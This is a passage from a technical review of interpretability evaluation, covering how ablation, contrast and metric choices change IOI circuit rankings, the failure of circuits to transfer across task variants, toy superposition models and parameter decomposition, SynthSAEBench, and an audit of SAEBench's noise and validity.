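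The replacement value can matter more than the algorithm, as Conmy and colleagues found when they tried zeros on IOI. Miller and colleagues surveyed such choices and concluded that faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Zhang and colleagues' measurements on IOI show roughly how large the effect is. They evaluated the hand-found circuit and three automatic ones, including one from Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. The last column uses constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's.

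| Circuit | Size | Average activations | Activations from another prompt | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

If the best circuit is the one with the score closest to 1, Edge Pruning ranks last when ablation uses average activations and first when it uses activations from another prompt. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits by their faithfulness under the second kind of ablation. EAP-IG's results are steady, but its circuit has 16 times as many connections as ACDC's. Still, if a paper reported only one of these columns, the choice of column could change which method ranked first, even with the same circuits.

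The choice of contrasting prompt is easier to overlook. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names. Later work often changes only the second mention of the subject, so that "John gave an apple to" becomes "Kristen gave an apple to". GPT-2's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so everything before the changed word is identical in the two runs. This includes the word after the first "John", where the two previous-token heads act. Any method that compares the two runs will therefore score that contribution as exactly zero, even though both heads are in the reference circuit.

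Sheng and Fu (2026) argue in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that, in IOI, swapping the two names and altering the sentence template can make different heads look necessary. The model's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether this difference reflects the mechanism or the choice of contrast.

The metric affects which heads count as important. The two negative name movers have some of the strongest direct effects on the logit difference, but they reduce it. A method that ranks heads by signed effect puts them near the bottom, and one that ranks by absolute effect puts them near the top. Switching from signed to absolute effect can therefore recover two more heads of the published circuit without any better insight into the model.

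Developers also have to decide whether to select heads or connections, and how to convert one into the other for comparison. Sheng and Fu show that a detail of that conversion can greatly change the result. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model they took the ten heads with the most selected connections, then divided the number of heads in both lists by the number in either. The overlap was 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken ties by the heads' listing order, which was the same for both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

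That experiment did not involve IOI, and a method that gives every head a distinct score avoids the problem. But a developer who converts connections to heads and then counts matches with the 26 heads should check for ties in the same way.

Three options for each of five settings already give 243 versions of one method. GPT-2 small is cheap enough to try them all.

### Circuits on other versions of the task

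Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote seven variants of IOI, including both name orders, sentences with three names, a passive version, labels such as "Person X" instead of names, and a version with an extra clause in the middle. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections, and set aside 200 prompts for testing.

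A low score on a new variant could simply mean that the variant is hard to explain with a circuit of that size. Rai and colleagues therefore compared the transferred circuit with one found on the new variant itself:

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here C_i is the circuit found on variant i, D_j is the test set for variant j, and f is faithfulness. Suppose that, when tested on three-name sentences, the circuit found on three-name sentences scores 0.90 and the one found on two-name sentences scores 0.60 (invented numbers). The shortfall is then 0.30. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which gave seven IOI pairs per model.

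| Model | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Only 3 of the 21 pairs transferred both ways, and none of those 3 were in GPT-2 small, the model that most IOI work uses. On a task where the model continues a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways, so some circuits can pass the test.

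Some of the IOI variants may require a different solution. In the version with an extra clause, Mary is on the phone before John hands over the drink. Both names then occur twice, so discarding the repeated name no longer works. GPT-2 small gets 68.4% of these right, compared with about 99% of the standard sentences. Wang and colleagues had fooled the model in the same way by adding a sentence that repeated the other name, after which it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. In the passive version, "John was given a drink by", the right answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver. A circuit that fails on these variants may still describe how the model handles the original templates, even though it doesn't cover everything that people call IOI.

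Researchers could instead find the circuit on a mixture of sentences, but a higher score would not prove that the result is one general mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts: addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama, the circuit found on the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as circuits found on each task alone. Each single-task circuit was nearly useless on the other task (−0.17 and 0.12). The mixed circuit had combined parts of both, which could not be inferred from its faithfulness.

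*Beyond Patching* tests milder changes in wording, using 15 paraphrases of each IOI sentence. It measures how much the model's gradients differ between paraphrases of one sentence, relative to how much they differ between sentences. The ratio was 0.57 for IOI, the second highest of twelve tasks, and 0.13 for a simple choice between "is" and "are". Methods that rank heads by gradients may therefore depend a good deal on wording on IOI. This measurement compares gradients rather than finished circuits, so it doesn't show how much faithfulness an IOI circuit loses on a paraphrase.

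### Circuits when the model is wrong

A circuit can also miss behaviour on the original templates. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated. They compared the circuit's choice of name with the model's, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. A circuit that always picked the correct name would agree with the model on every prompt in the first group and none in the second.

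The four circuits in the faithfulness table came close to that. With average activations, they agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right and on 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-found circuit matched 15.2% of the model's errors, even though its faithfulness was 0.956. The mismatch on errors barely affects an average over all prompts, because the model gets less than 1% of them wrong.

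The gap remained in every IOI comparison when Zhang and colleagues matched right and wrong prompts by how close the model's decision was. Closeness therefore doesn't explain the gap, even though the model's errors tend to be close decisions, which a small disturbance can flip. Giving errors half of the total weight when running ACDC raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on the other prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

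They then searched for heads to add to the hand-found circuit. An extension with 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 fresh prompts, and lowered it by only 0.41 percentage points on the prompts the model got right. The best random extension of the same kind reached 41.3%. Much of the improvement involved the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information from that word with information from "snack", 107 of the 137 newly explained errors became correct answers. The standard account of IOI is about names and their positions, and has no role for the object.

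The extension includes five first-layer heads that change how the model represents the correct name, and three of them are not on the published list of 26. A method that found those three would lose precision when scored against that list, even though they help explain what the model does.

The gap depends on the task and the method. On Docstring, where the model is wrong about a third of the time, the EAP-IG circuit matched 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors with average activations. The hand-found Docstring circuit matched 77.1% of correct answers but only 35.8% of errors, so frequent errors don't guarantee that a circuit will match them as well as it matches correct answers.

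### Looking for methods tuned to IOI

The tests on variants and errors show that particular circuits are narrow or incomplete, but not that anyone overfitted a method to IOI. Even an excellent method would return a narrow circuit if run only on narrow data. Rai and colleagues reran EAP-IG on each variant and judged the old circuit against the new one. If EAP-IG worked poorly on unfamiliar sentences, both circuits could get low scores, and the gap between them might stay small.

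Evidence of tuning has to come from a method's settings and from its performance elsewhere. *Beyond Patching* describes how one setting was chosen. Its method averages gradients over several paraphrases, and to decide how many to use, the researchers tested seven values from 2 to 15 and measured how many of the 26 IOI heads appeared in the method's top 26. Five paraphrases recovered 16 of the heads (61.5%), and two recovered 15 (57.7%). The researchers chose five, partly because of this overlap and partly because it gives the later steps more data, and used it for all twelve tasks. They later describe the recovery of IOI heads as strong outside validation achieved "without using IOI as a target", although they had used IOI to help choose the number of paraphrases.

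The harm is probably small. Average precision was slightly higher with two paraphrases than with five, but the difference was well within the variation between seeds, so the number of paraphrases hardly matters on IOI. On GPT-2 small, the method does about as well as the EAP variants on most of the other tasks, but it needs more heads to reach the same effect on three, which concern pronouns, prices and professions. This pattern could come from tuning the method to IOI, or from the method suiting some tasks better than others.

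Results on a second model are just as hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, the method found a group of IOI-specific units, nearly all of them heads on Wang and colleagues' list. Keeping only the directions associated with that group raised the logit difference on IOI by 0.67. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the corresponding group had no clear effect (−0.05). Yet the method's overall ranking of heads for IOI in Pythia was about as good as those of the EAP variants. The researchers suspect that Pythia's IOI circuit is more spread out, which would mean the difference comes from the model rather than from tuning.

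A change in a method's rank between models doesn't by itself show that the method was tuned to IOI. A developer who chose a method from MIB's IOI results for GPT-2 small would have picked exact patching, which was the wrong method for Qwen-2.5, but exact patching didn't gain its lead through repeated adjustment. Showing tuning would require knowing which settings a team tried on IOI and comparing the chosen version with the rejected ones on other tasks. Changing only the names, as in MIB's IOI test set, would leave the sentence structure and the model the same. An AI agent developing a method may also have already read which heads to look for.

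The number of paraphrases would be a good first case. Researchers could choose it once on IOI and once on another task, then compare the two choices on the remaining ten tasks by measuring how quickly corrupting the top-ranked heads damages performance. This measure requires no answer key. The other tasks have five paraphrases per prompt, which is enough to compare using two, three and five.

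## What toy superposition models and synthetic features reward

Developers usually first test feature-finding methods on a toy superposition model, a network with a single weight matrix whose features they choose.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained such a network to copy its input through a bottleneck:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

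The input x lists the strengths of n features. The matrix W compresses them into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and Wᵀ expands them again. The bias b shifts each output, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, so anyone with the weights can read off the true feature directions.

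When a toy model has two dimensions for five features of differing importance, the solution it learns depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always present, the model represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

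Suppose the pentagon's five directions all have length 1 (a trained model also adjusts the lengths). Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while the other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). A bias of −0.31 cancels the two false positives and ReLU removes the negatives, which leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, WᵀWx is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5). After the bias and ReLU, only feature 2 remains, even though it was absent from the input. At 90% sparsity, two or more features occur together in only about 8% of inputs, so the model can tolerate such mistakes.

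This basic setup relies on several assumptions that may not hold in a language model. The features are independent, whereas concepts in text often appear together. The experimenter knows how many features there are. Each feature has a single fixed direction, and none is a special case of another, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". Elhage and colleagues were unsure what would carry over to real networks, and thought the neat geometry was probably at least partly peculiar to their model.

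Merging two features into one latent can improve an SAE's reconstruction without using more latents if the features tend to fire together, but it helps little if they are independent. An SAE design that separates features well on the toy model, where they are independent, may therefore merge features that tend to fire together in other data.

The toy model also favours methods that analyse weights, because each of its weights belongs to only one feature. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) calls this highly unlikely in real models. The paper's harder version trains the same architecture to output weighted sums of its inputs, which forces the computations to share weights.

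### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition is one method developed on the toy model. It splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts that should each carry out one piece of the computation. On the toy model, each part should hold one column of W and zeros elsewhere, because the network needs a column only when the corresponding feature is present.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an attribution-based version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It trains a set of components to add up to the original weights. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps a preset number of them (k per input on average), and trains those to reproduce the network's output. It also uses a penalty to keep each component simple.

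They tested it with five features in two dimensions and with 40 features in ten. For each column of W, they found the component whose corresponding column was closest in direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the larger one, although the recovered columns were about 11% and 6% too short. These scores don't show that the method separated the features, since the undivided matrix W would score a perfect 1 for both direction and length. The evidence of separation comes from their plots, which show each component holding one column.

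Braun and colleagues describe training in the five-feature case as very brittle. To get their result, they had to compute the gradients on the components instead of on the original network, a change that did not help in other settings. They suspect that the cause was the heavy overlap between features in two dimensions. If so, they made, and openly reported, a design choice that suited a peculiarity of one testbed.

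The choice of k was a bigger problem. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the attribution-based method found the right components only within a very narrow range of settings, and that k in particular would usually be unknown outside toy models. In a toy model, whoever generates the data knows roughly how many features each input contains.

Their stochastic version doesn't need k. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each reading from one direction and writing to another. For each input, a small network predicts every piece's importance, g, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes g towards zero. A piece can keep a low g only if removing any amount of it leaves the output unchanged.

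On both toy models the cosine similarity rose to 1.000, with lengths within about 1% of the correct ones. The method also worked when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an extra matrix that leaves its input unchanged, where the older method had failed. It is still sensitive to the weight on the importance penalty. In a larger toy model, too small a weight made several pieces respond to one feature. Too large a weight split a part that belonged together, but it also worsened reconstruction, so a developer could notice the problem without knowing the correct answer. On toy networks with several layers, the results varied with the random seed.

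### An answer key that changed

Braun and colleagues built that larger toy model, which seems to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both teams treated its ground truth as known, but the two methods gave different results for its output matrix. The attribution-based method split the matrix into 100 parts, while the stochastic method found a single part made of 50 pieces that always act together.

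Bushnaq and colleagues at first considered both answers possible, then decided that the second was right and that a badly chosen k had caused the first. They had reasons beyond their own method's output, including a better match with what individual neurons contribute. But when a method has helped decide which answer counts as correct, its agreement with that answer is weak evidence that it works.

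The model also differed from its description. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its surprisingly good performance to training labels that accidentally mixed the inputs together. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. Both methods may still have described the trained weights correctly, but that would no longer show that they can handle a network that computes more functions than it has neurons.

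### From toy models to language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), one of the first steps towards language models, applied the stochastic method to a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial copying task, and to GPT-2 small on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. With so little data, training can build a new computation from the idle pieces instead of describing the original one.

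Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They had to reverse some choices that had worked on toy models. The 2025 paper had listed as an advantage that rank-one pieces need no separate penalty for simplicity. On language models, some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, and the team added such a penalty. They also replaced the tiny importance predictors, which each took only one piece's activation as input, with a transformer that takes activations from every layer. They then added an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to remove pieces predicted to be unimportant. They call the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

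VPD used about 205 of roughly 10,000 live pieces at each token, and the pieces tended to respond to coherent kinds of text. Reconstruction was much weaker than on the toy models. With only the pieces VPD marked as important, the network predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training compute. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for an SAE that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The adversary could still break the model. The KL divergence from the original's output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The team wants more robustness than this, though it doesn't consider complete robustness desirable.

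*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, puts the largest of these demonstrations at about 100 million parameters and treats scalability as an open question. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran a test on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, which introduces a rival method, ASPD, that ties each piece to a feature in the activations. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. In the intruder test, a language model is given four texts on which one piece is active and a fifth on which a different piece is active, and must pick the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.2. In the editing test, they removed the pieces most relevant to a chosen feature and measured how specifically that feature changed, compared with removing random pieces.

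| Model | Intruder test, VPD | Intruder test, ASPD | Editing vs random, VPD | Editing vs random, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9× | 3.1× |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5× | 2.7× |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9× | 6.7× |

VPD's developers, who trained it on all of a model's matrices together, might have got better results. But Cao and colleagues also tried a more favourable rule for deciding when a VPD piece is active, and VPD's intruder scores on the two larger models stayed near chance. They suspect that VPD learns too little from the model's final output when many layers lie in between. Toy models with one to three layers would hardly reveal this weakness. The weakness can explain only part of the gap, because giving VPD a training signal at the matrix itself raised its intruder scores only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24.

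Near-perfect recovery on the toy model was therefore weak evidence of how well the method would do on larger networks. Finding out whether the toy models also led developers to choose the wrong variant would require running the rejected variants on the larger models too.

### Building more realistic features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) relaxes some of the toy model's assumptions. It generates activations directly, without a network, from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a random direction, nudged away from the others. Each activation is produced in four steps.

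1. They decide which features fire. Frequencies follow a Zipfian curve, which has a few common features and many rare ones, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. Correlated random draws make some features tend to fire together.
2. They draw a strength for each feature that fires.
3. They apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees with four branches at each node. A child can fire only if its parent does, at most one child of each parent can fire, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger.
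4. They multiply each direction by its strength and add everything up, along with a constant.

About 34 features fire in an average sample. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs on language models to be narrower than the true number of features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU. Two of the toy model's assumptions remain, namely that the features are fixed linear directions and that their number is known.

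The benchmark has two main scores. The feature-matching similarity, which they call the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) · Σ |w_j · d_i|

Here w_j is the decoder direction of latent j, and d_i is the direction of its partner feature. Both are unit vectors, and L and N are the numbers of latents and features. Each feature can have only one partner, so an SAE can't score well by learning the same feature many times.

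F1 measures how closely each latent's firing matches the presence of the true feature most similar to it in direction. Suppose a latent fires 100 times, 80 of them when its feature is present, and the feature occurs 160 times in all. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. The benchmark reports the average over all latents. Several latents may be matched to the same feature, so F1 alone could overrate an SAE with many duplicate latents, which a separate uniqueness score would detect.

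### Why Matryoshka SAEs lead

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five kinds of SAE, with five seeds at each sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. This encourages the first latents to represent general concepts but makes the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate. The design suits a benchmark that has general and specific features built in. The first three groups also contain 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, exactly the numbers of features on the top three levels of the benchmark's hierarchy. This match may be a coincidence, and it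 can't fully explain the Matryoshka SAEs' lead, since they also led with a deeper hierarchy that branches differently. Running the comparison with the hierarchy switched off would show how much of the lead depends on it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned some of the baselines on the benchmark. They adjusted several settings of JumpReLU, another of the five designs, to suit the synthetic data. For Matryoshka SAEs, they developed a new training loss that revives latents that have stopped firing, and it helped most when few latents were active. The scores hardly vary between seeds, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the differences, and fitting to the benchmark's quirks is the more serious concern.

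### How Matching Pursuit reconstructs without learning the features

Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. An ordinary SAE decides on all its latents at once. Matching Pursuit chooses them one at a time: it finds the latent most similar to the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left, r:

r_new = r − (w · r) w

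Each step reduces the squared error by (w · r)², whether or not the corresponding feature is present.

In the pentagon, if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. Even with all five correct directions, Matching Pursuit would choose feature 2 and reconstruct the activation perfectly in one step, finding an absent feature and missing both present ones. No method could avoid this in two dimensions, because the activation is the same as for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. In 768 dimensions exact coincidences are rare, but any remainder overlaps slightly with many latents, and Matching Pursuit always chooses the one that overlaps most.

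Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As overlap increased, reconstruction got worse for every kind of SAE except Matching Pursuit, whose reconstruction improved while its F1 and MCC fell. A developer who tuned SAEs on reconstruction alone would have kept Matching Pursuit, even though it was exploiting the overlap. The experiment required known features and control over their overlap, so nobody could have run it on a language model.

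### Is the benchmark a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a language model. But a design may succeed on it by relying on linear directions or tidy feature trees that language models lack, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso advise checking promising designs on language models too.

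The lower-bound claim holds only if the synthetic data is easier in every way that matters, the same assumption that weakened the minimum bar for compiled circuits. The SynthSAEBench paper's own calculations contradict this assumption. A feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15 in the synthetic data, whereas ten trillion features with random directions would overlap by less than 0.1 in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions. SynthSAEBench may therefore be harder in this respect than a large modern model, and a design could fail on the benchmark because of interference that it would rarely meet in such a model.

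Rankings can also depend on a setting whose realistic value nobody knows. The L1 SAE, the oldest of the five designs, does poorly in the standard benchmark. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more from sample to sample, it achieved the best MCC, and they don't know why.

"Failure" also needs a threshold. None of the five designs recovered the features perfectly, partly because 4,096 latents are too few to represent 16,384 features one-to-one, so all five would fail a strict test. In practice, developers use the benchmark to choose the better of two imperfect designs. Even with a valid lower bound, they would not know whether the design that does better on the benchmark also does better on a language model.

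The argument for using the rankings is that five results from language models reappear in the synthetic data. Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Classifiers trained on the correct answers beat SAEs, which is expected on almost any data because SAEs never see those answers. Allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision, which is also expected on almost any data. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, another standard design, perform about equally well, but only after the adjustments to JumpReLU.

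The other two results are more informative, because a benchmark could easily have got either one wrong. On SAEBench, as on the synthetic data, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do poorly despite good reconstruction. But SynthSAEBench's designers knew both results beforehand, and they included correlation and hierarchy because earlier work had shown that SAEs struggle with them. Agreement with known results makes the benchmark plausible but doesn't show that it can predict new ones. To show that, a developer would have to rank untested designs on SynthSAEBench, record the ranking, and then train the same designs on language models. The early language-model trials of the AI-tuned SAE come closest to such a test.

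## Measuring a benchmark's noise and validity before tuning on it

Comparing SAE designs on a language model requires a score that works on such models, and that score usually comes from SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, published an audit of its scores. A method developer can run the audit's tests on any benchmark before optimising for it.

### What the scores measure

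Chanin audited five of SAEBench's eight measures, plus sae-probes, a later addition. Of the other three, the audit used reconstruction error as a reference and left out two, one that diagnoses a single type of failure and one that needs chat models.

| Score | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Pick the k latents whose average activation differs most between, say, French and other texts. Train a simple classifier on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. |
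| sae-probes | Do the same with 113 datasets instead of 5, and choose the classifier's settings by cross-validation. |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Train one classifier per profession. Set the N latents that matter most to one classifier to zero, and compare its loss of accuracy with the average loss of the others. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier to recognise professions using only male professors and female nurses, so that it can rely on gender. Set the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the bias disappears. |
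| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, then predict from the description which other texts will. |
| RAVEL | Edit latents to change one fact about an entity, such as which country Paris is in, and check that the model's other beliefs about it, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. |

"TPP top-50" means TPP with N = 50. SCR is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. As an invented example, suppose the biased classifier is right 60% of the time on balanced data, a classifier trained on the intended concept is right 95% of the time, and removing the gender latents raises the biased classifier to 67%. SCR is then (67 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.2.

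### Rerunning one SAE with new seeds

Karvonen and colleagues required SAEBench's metrics to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random seed achieves this, but it also hides how much a score depends on which texts and latents the program samples. Chanin therefore ran each evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the seed, so any difference between runs was noise.

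| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
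| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |

Relative noise, the standard deviation divided by the mean, reached 39% for TPP top-10. These percentages can mislead because they grow as the mean approaches zero. For example, SCR top-500 and TPP top-50 have nearly the same standard deviation, but their relative noise differs almost fourfold. To judge a gap between two SAEs, a developer needs the standard deviation itself, which is in the same units as the score.

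The last column provides this. If one run has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation s√2. With s known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × s to be significant at the 95% level. But five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

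With one run per SAE, the smallest detectable difference on sae-probes at k = 5 is 3.93 × 0.002 = 0.008, so a lead of 0.005 isn't enough to call one SAE better. On TPP top-50, it is 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083. The SAE scored only 0.094 there, so a rival would have to score almost twice as much for the difference to be detectable.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. The audit's formula gives about 2.27 s for three runs and 1.46 s for five, although the audit's text lists 1.6 s and 1.0 s. With five runs per SAE, the threshold for TPP top-50 would fall to about 0.031.

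The rule has three limits. First, noise varies between SAEs. The standard deviation of SCR top-500 was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small, so developers should measure the noise on their own SAEs. All the reruns, on four SAEs, took only about 40 GPU-hours and $30 in language-model fees. Second, the rule covers only one planned comparison, and a variant chosen as the best of many needs a larger lead. Third, the rule shows only that one trained SAE scores higher than another, and retraining both could change that result.

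RAVEL's combined score has low noise only because the variation in its two parts mostly cancels out. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged. Each part has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.001, so the two must move in opposite directions from run to run. A developer who reported only the first part would need a lead of 0.075 instead of 0.004.

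### Comparing scores with a known answer

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, on SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known. Synthetic versions of the tasks used known features in place of professions and languages. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs matched their ranking by MCC, which measures the similarity between learned and true feature directions. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

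| Score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At top-500, SCR tended to rank better SAEs lower. Even at the standard top-10 setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin had built from the true features. TPP at its standard top-10 setting was unrelated to MCC. It was more closely related to MCC (0.42) on rare features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn, where a valid score should show no relationship.

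Sparse probing did best, but it saturates. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is also a poor measure of whether latents fire at the right times. Its correlation with F1 was −0.22 at k = 16, probably because the classifier sets its own threshold, so latents that fire too often can still score well.

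In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and sparse probing and automated interpretability hardly changed, because all three use only the encoder. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. So sae-probes, the most repeatable score in the suite, can't detect a ruined decoder, and anyone tuning on it should also track reconstruction error.

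Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so this test can't show whether they track true quality. The results also depend on the synthetic data. SCR top-10's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three altered versions of the data, though each correlation is imprecise because it came from only five trained SAEs.

### Following scores through training

More training should usually improve an SAE, so a valid score should rise as training continues. Chanin tracked two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. Most scores rose, but TPP and SCR at top-500 fell, so optimising for them would favour stopping training early. TPP fell by 0.03 to 0.06 per billion tokens, and SCR fell even at top-10 for both BatchTopK SAEs.

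This contradicts a December 2024 post in which Karvonen and colleagues reported that SAEBench's metrics consistently increase on average during training. In their later paper, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model, which was a warning sign. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned against reading much into this, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

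A score that falls during training doesn't by itself prove that a metric is bad, because training can make some properties of an SAE worse. The same 2024 post noted that training increases feature absorption, in which a general latent such as "starts with S" stops firing on some words because a more specific latent has taken over. The case against SCR top-500 is strong because it also failed on synthetic data, where the answer is known. TPP is harder to judge, because at top-10 it rises with training but is unrelated to MCC, while at top-500 it tracks MCC but falls with training. None of the TPP settings that the audit put through both tests passed both.

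### Telling similar SAEs apart

Developers mostly choose between close variants of one design. To examine this case, Chanin used the four Matryoshka variants that each had three training seeds. These variants differ only in the number of latent-group sizes sampled at each training step. The audit split the variation in each score into differences between variants, between training seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

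| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, combined | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR top-10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 20%: four basic statistics such as reconstruction error, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL's combined score. For sparse probing at k = 1, the training seed mattered far more than the design choice under test.

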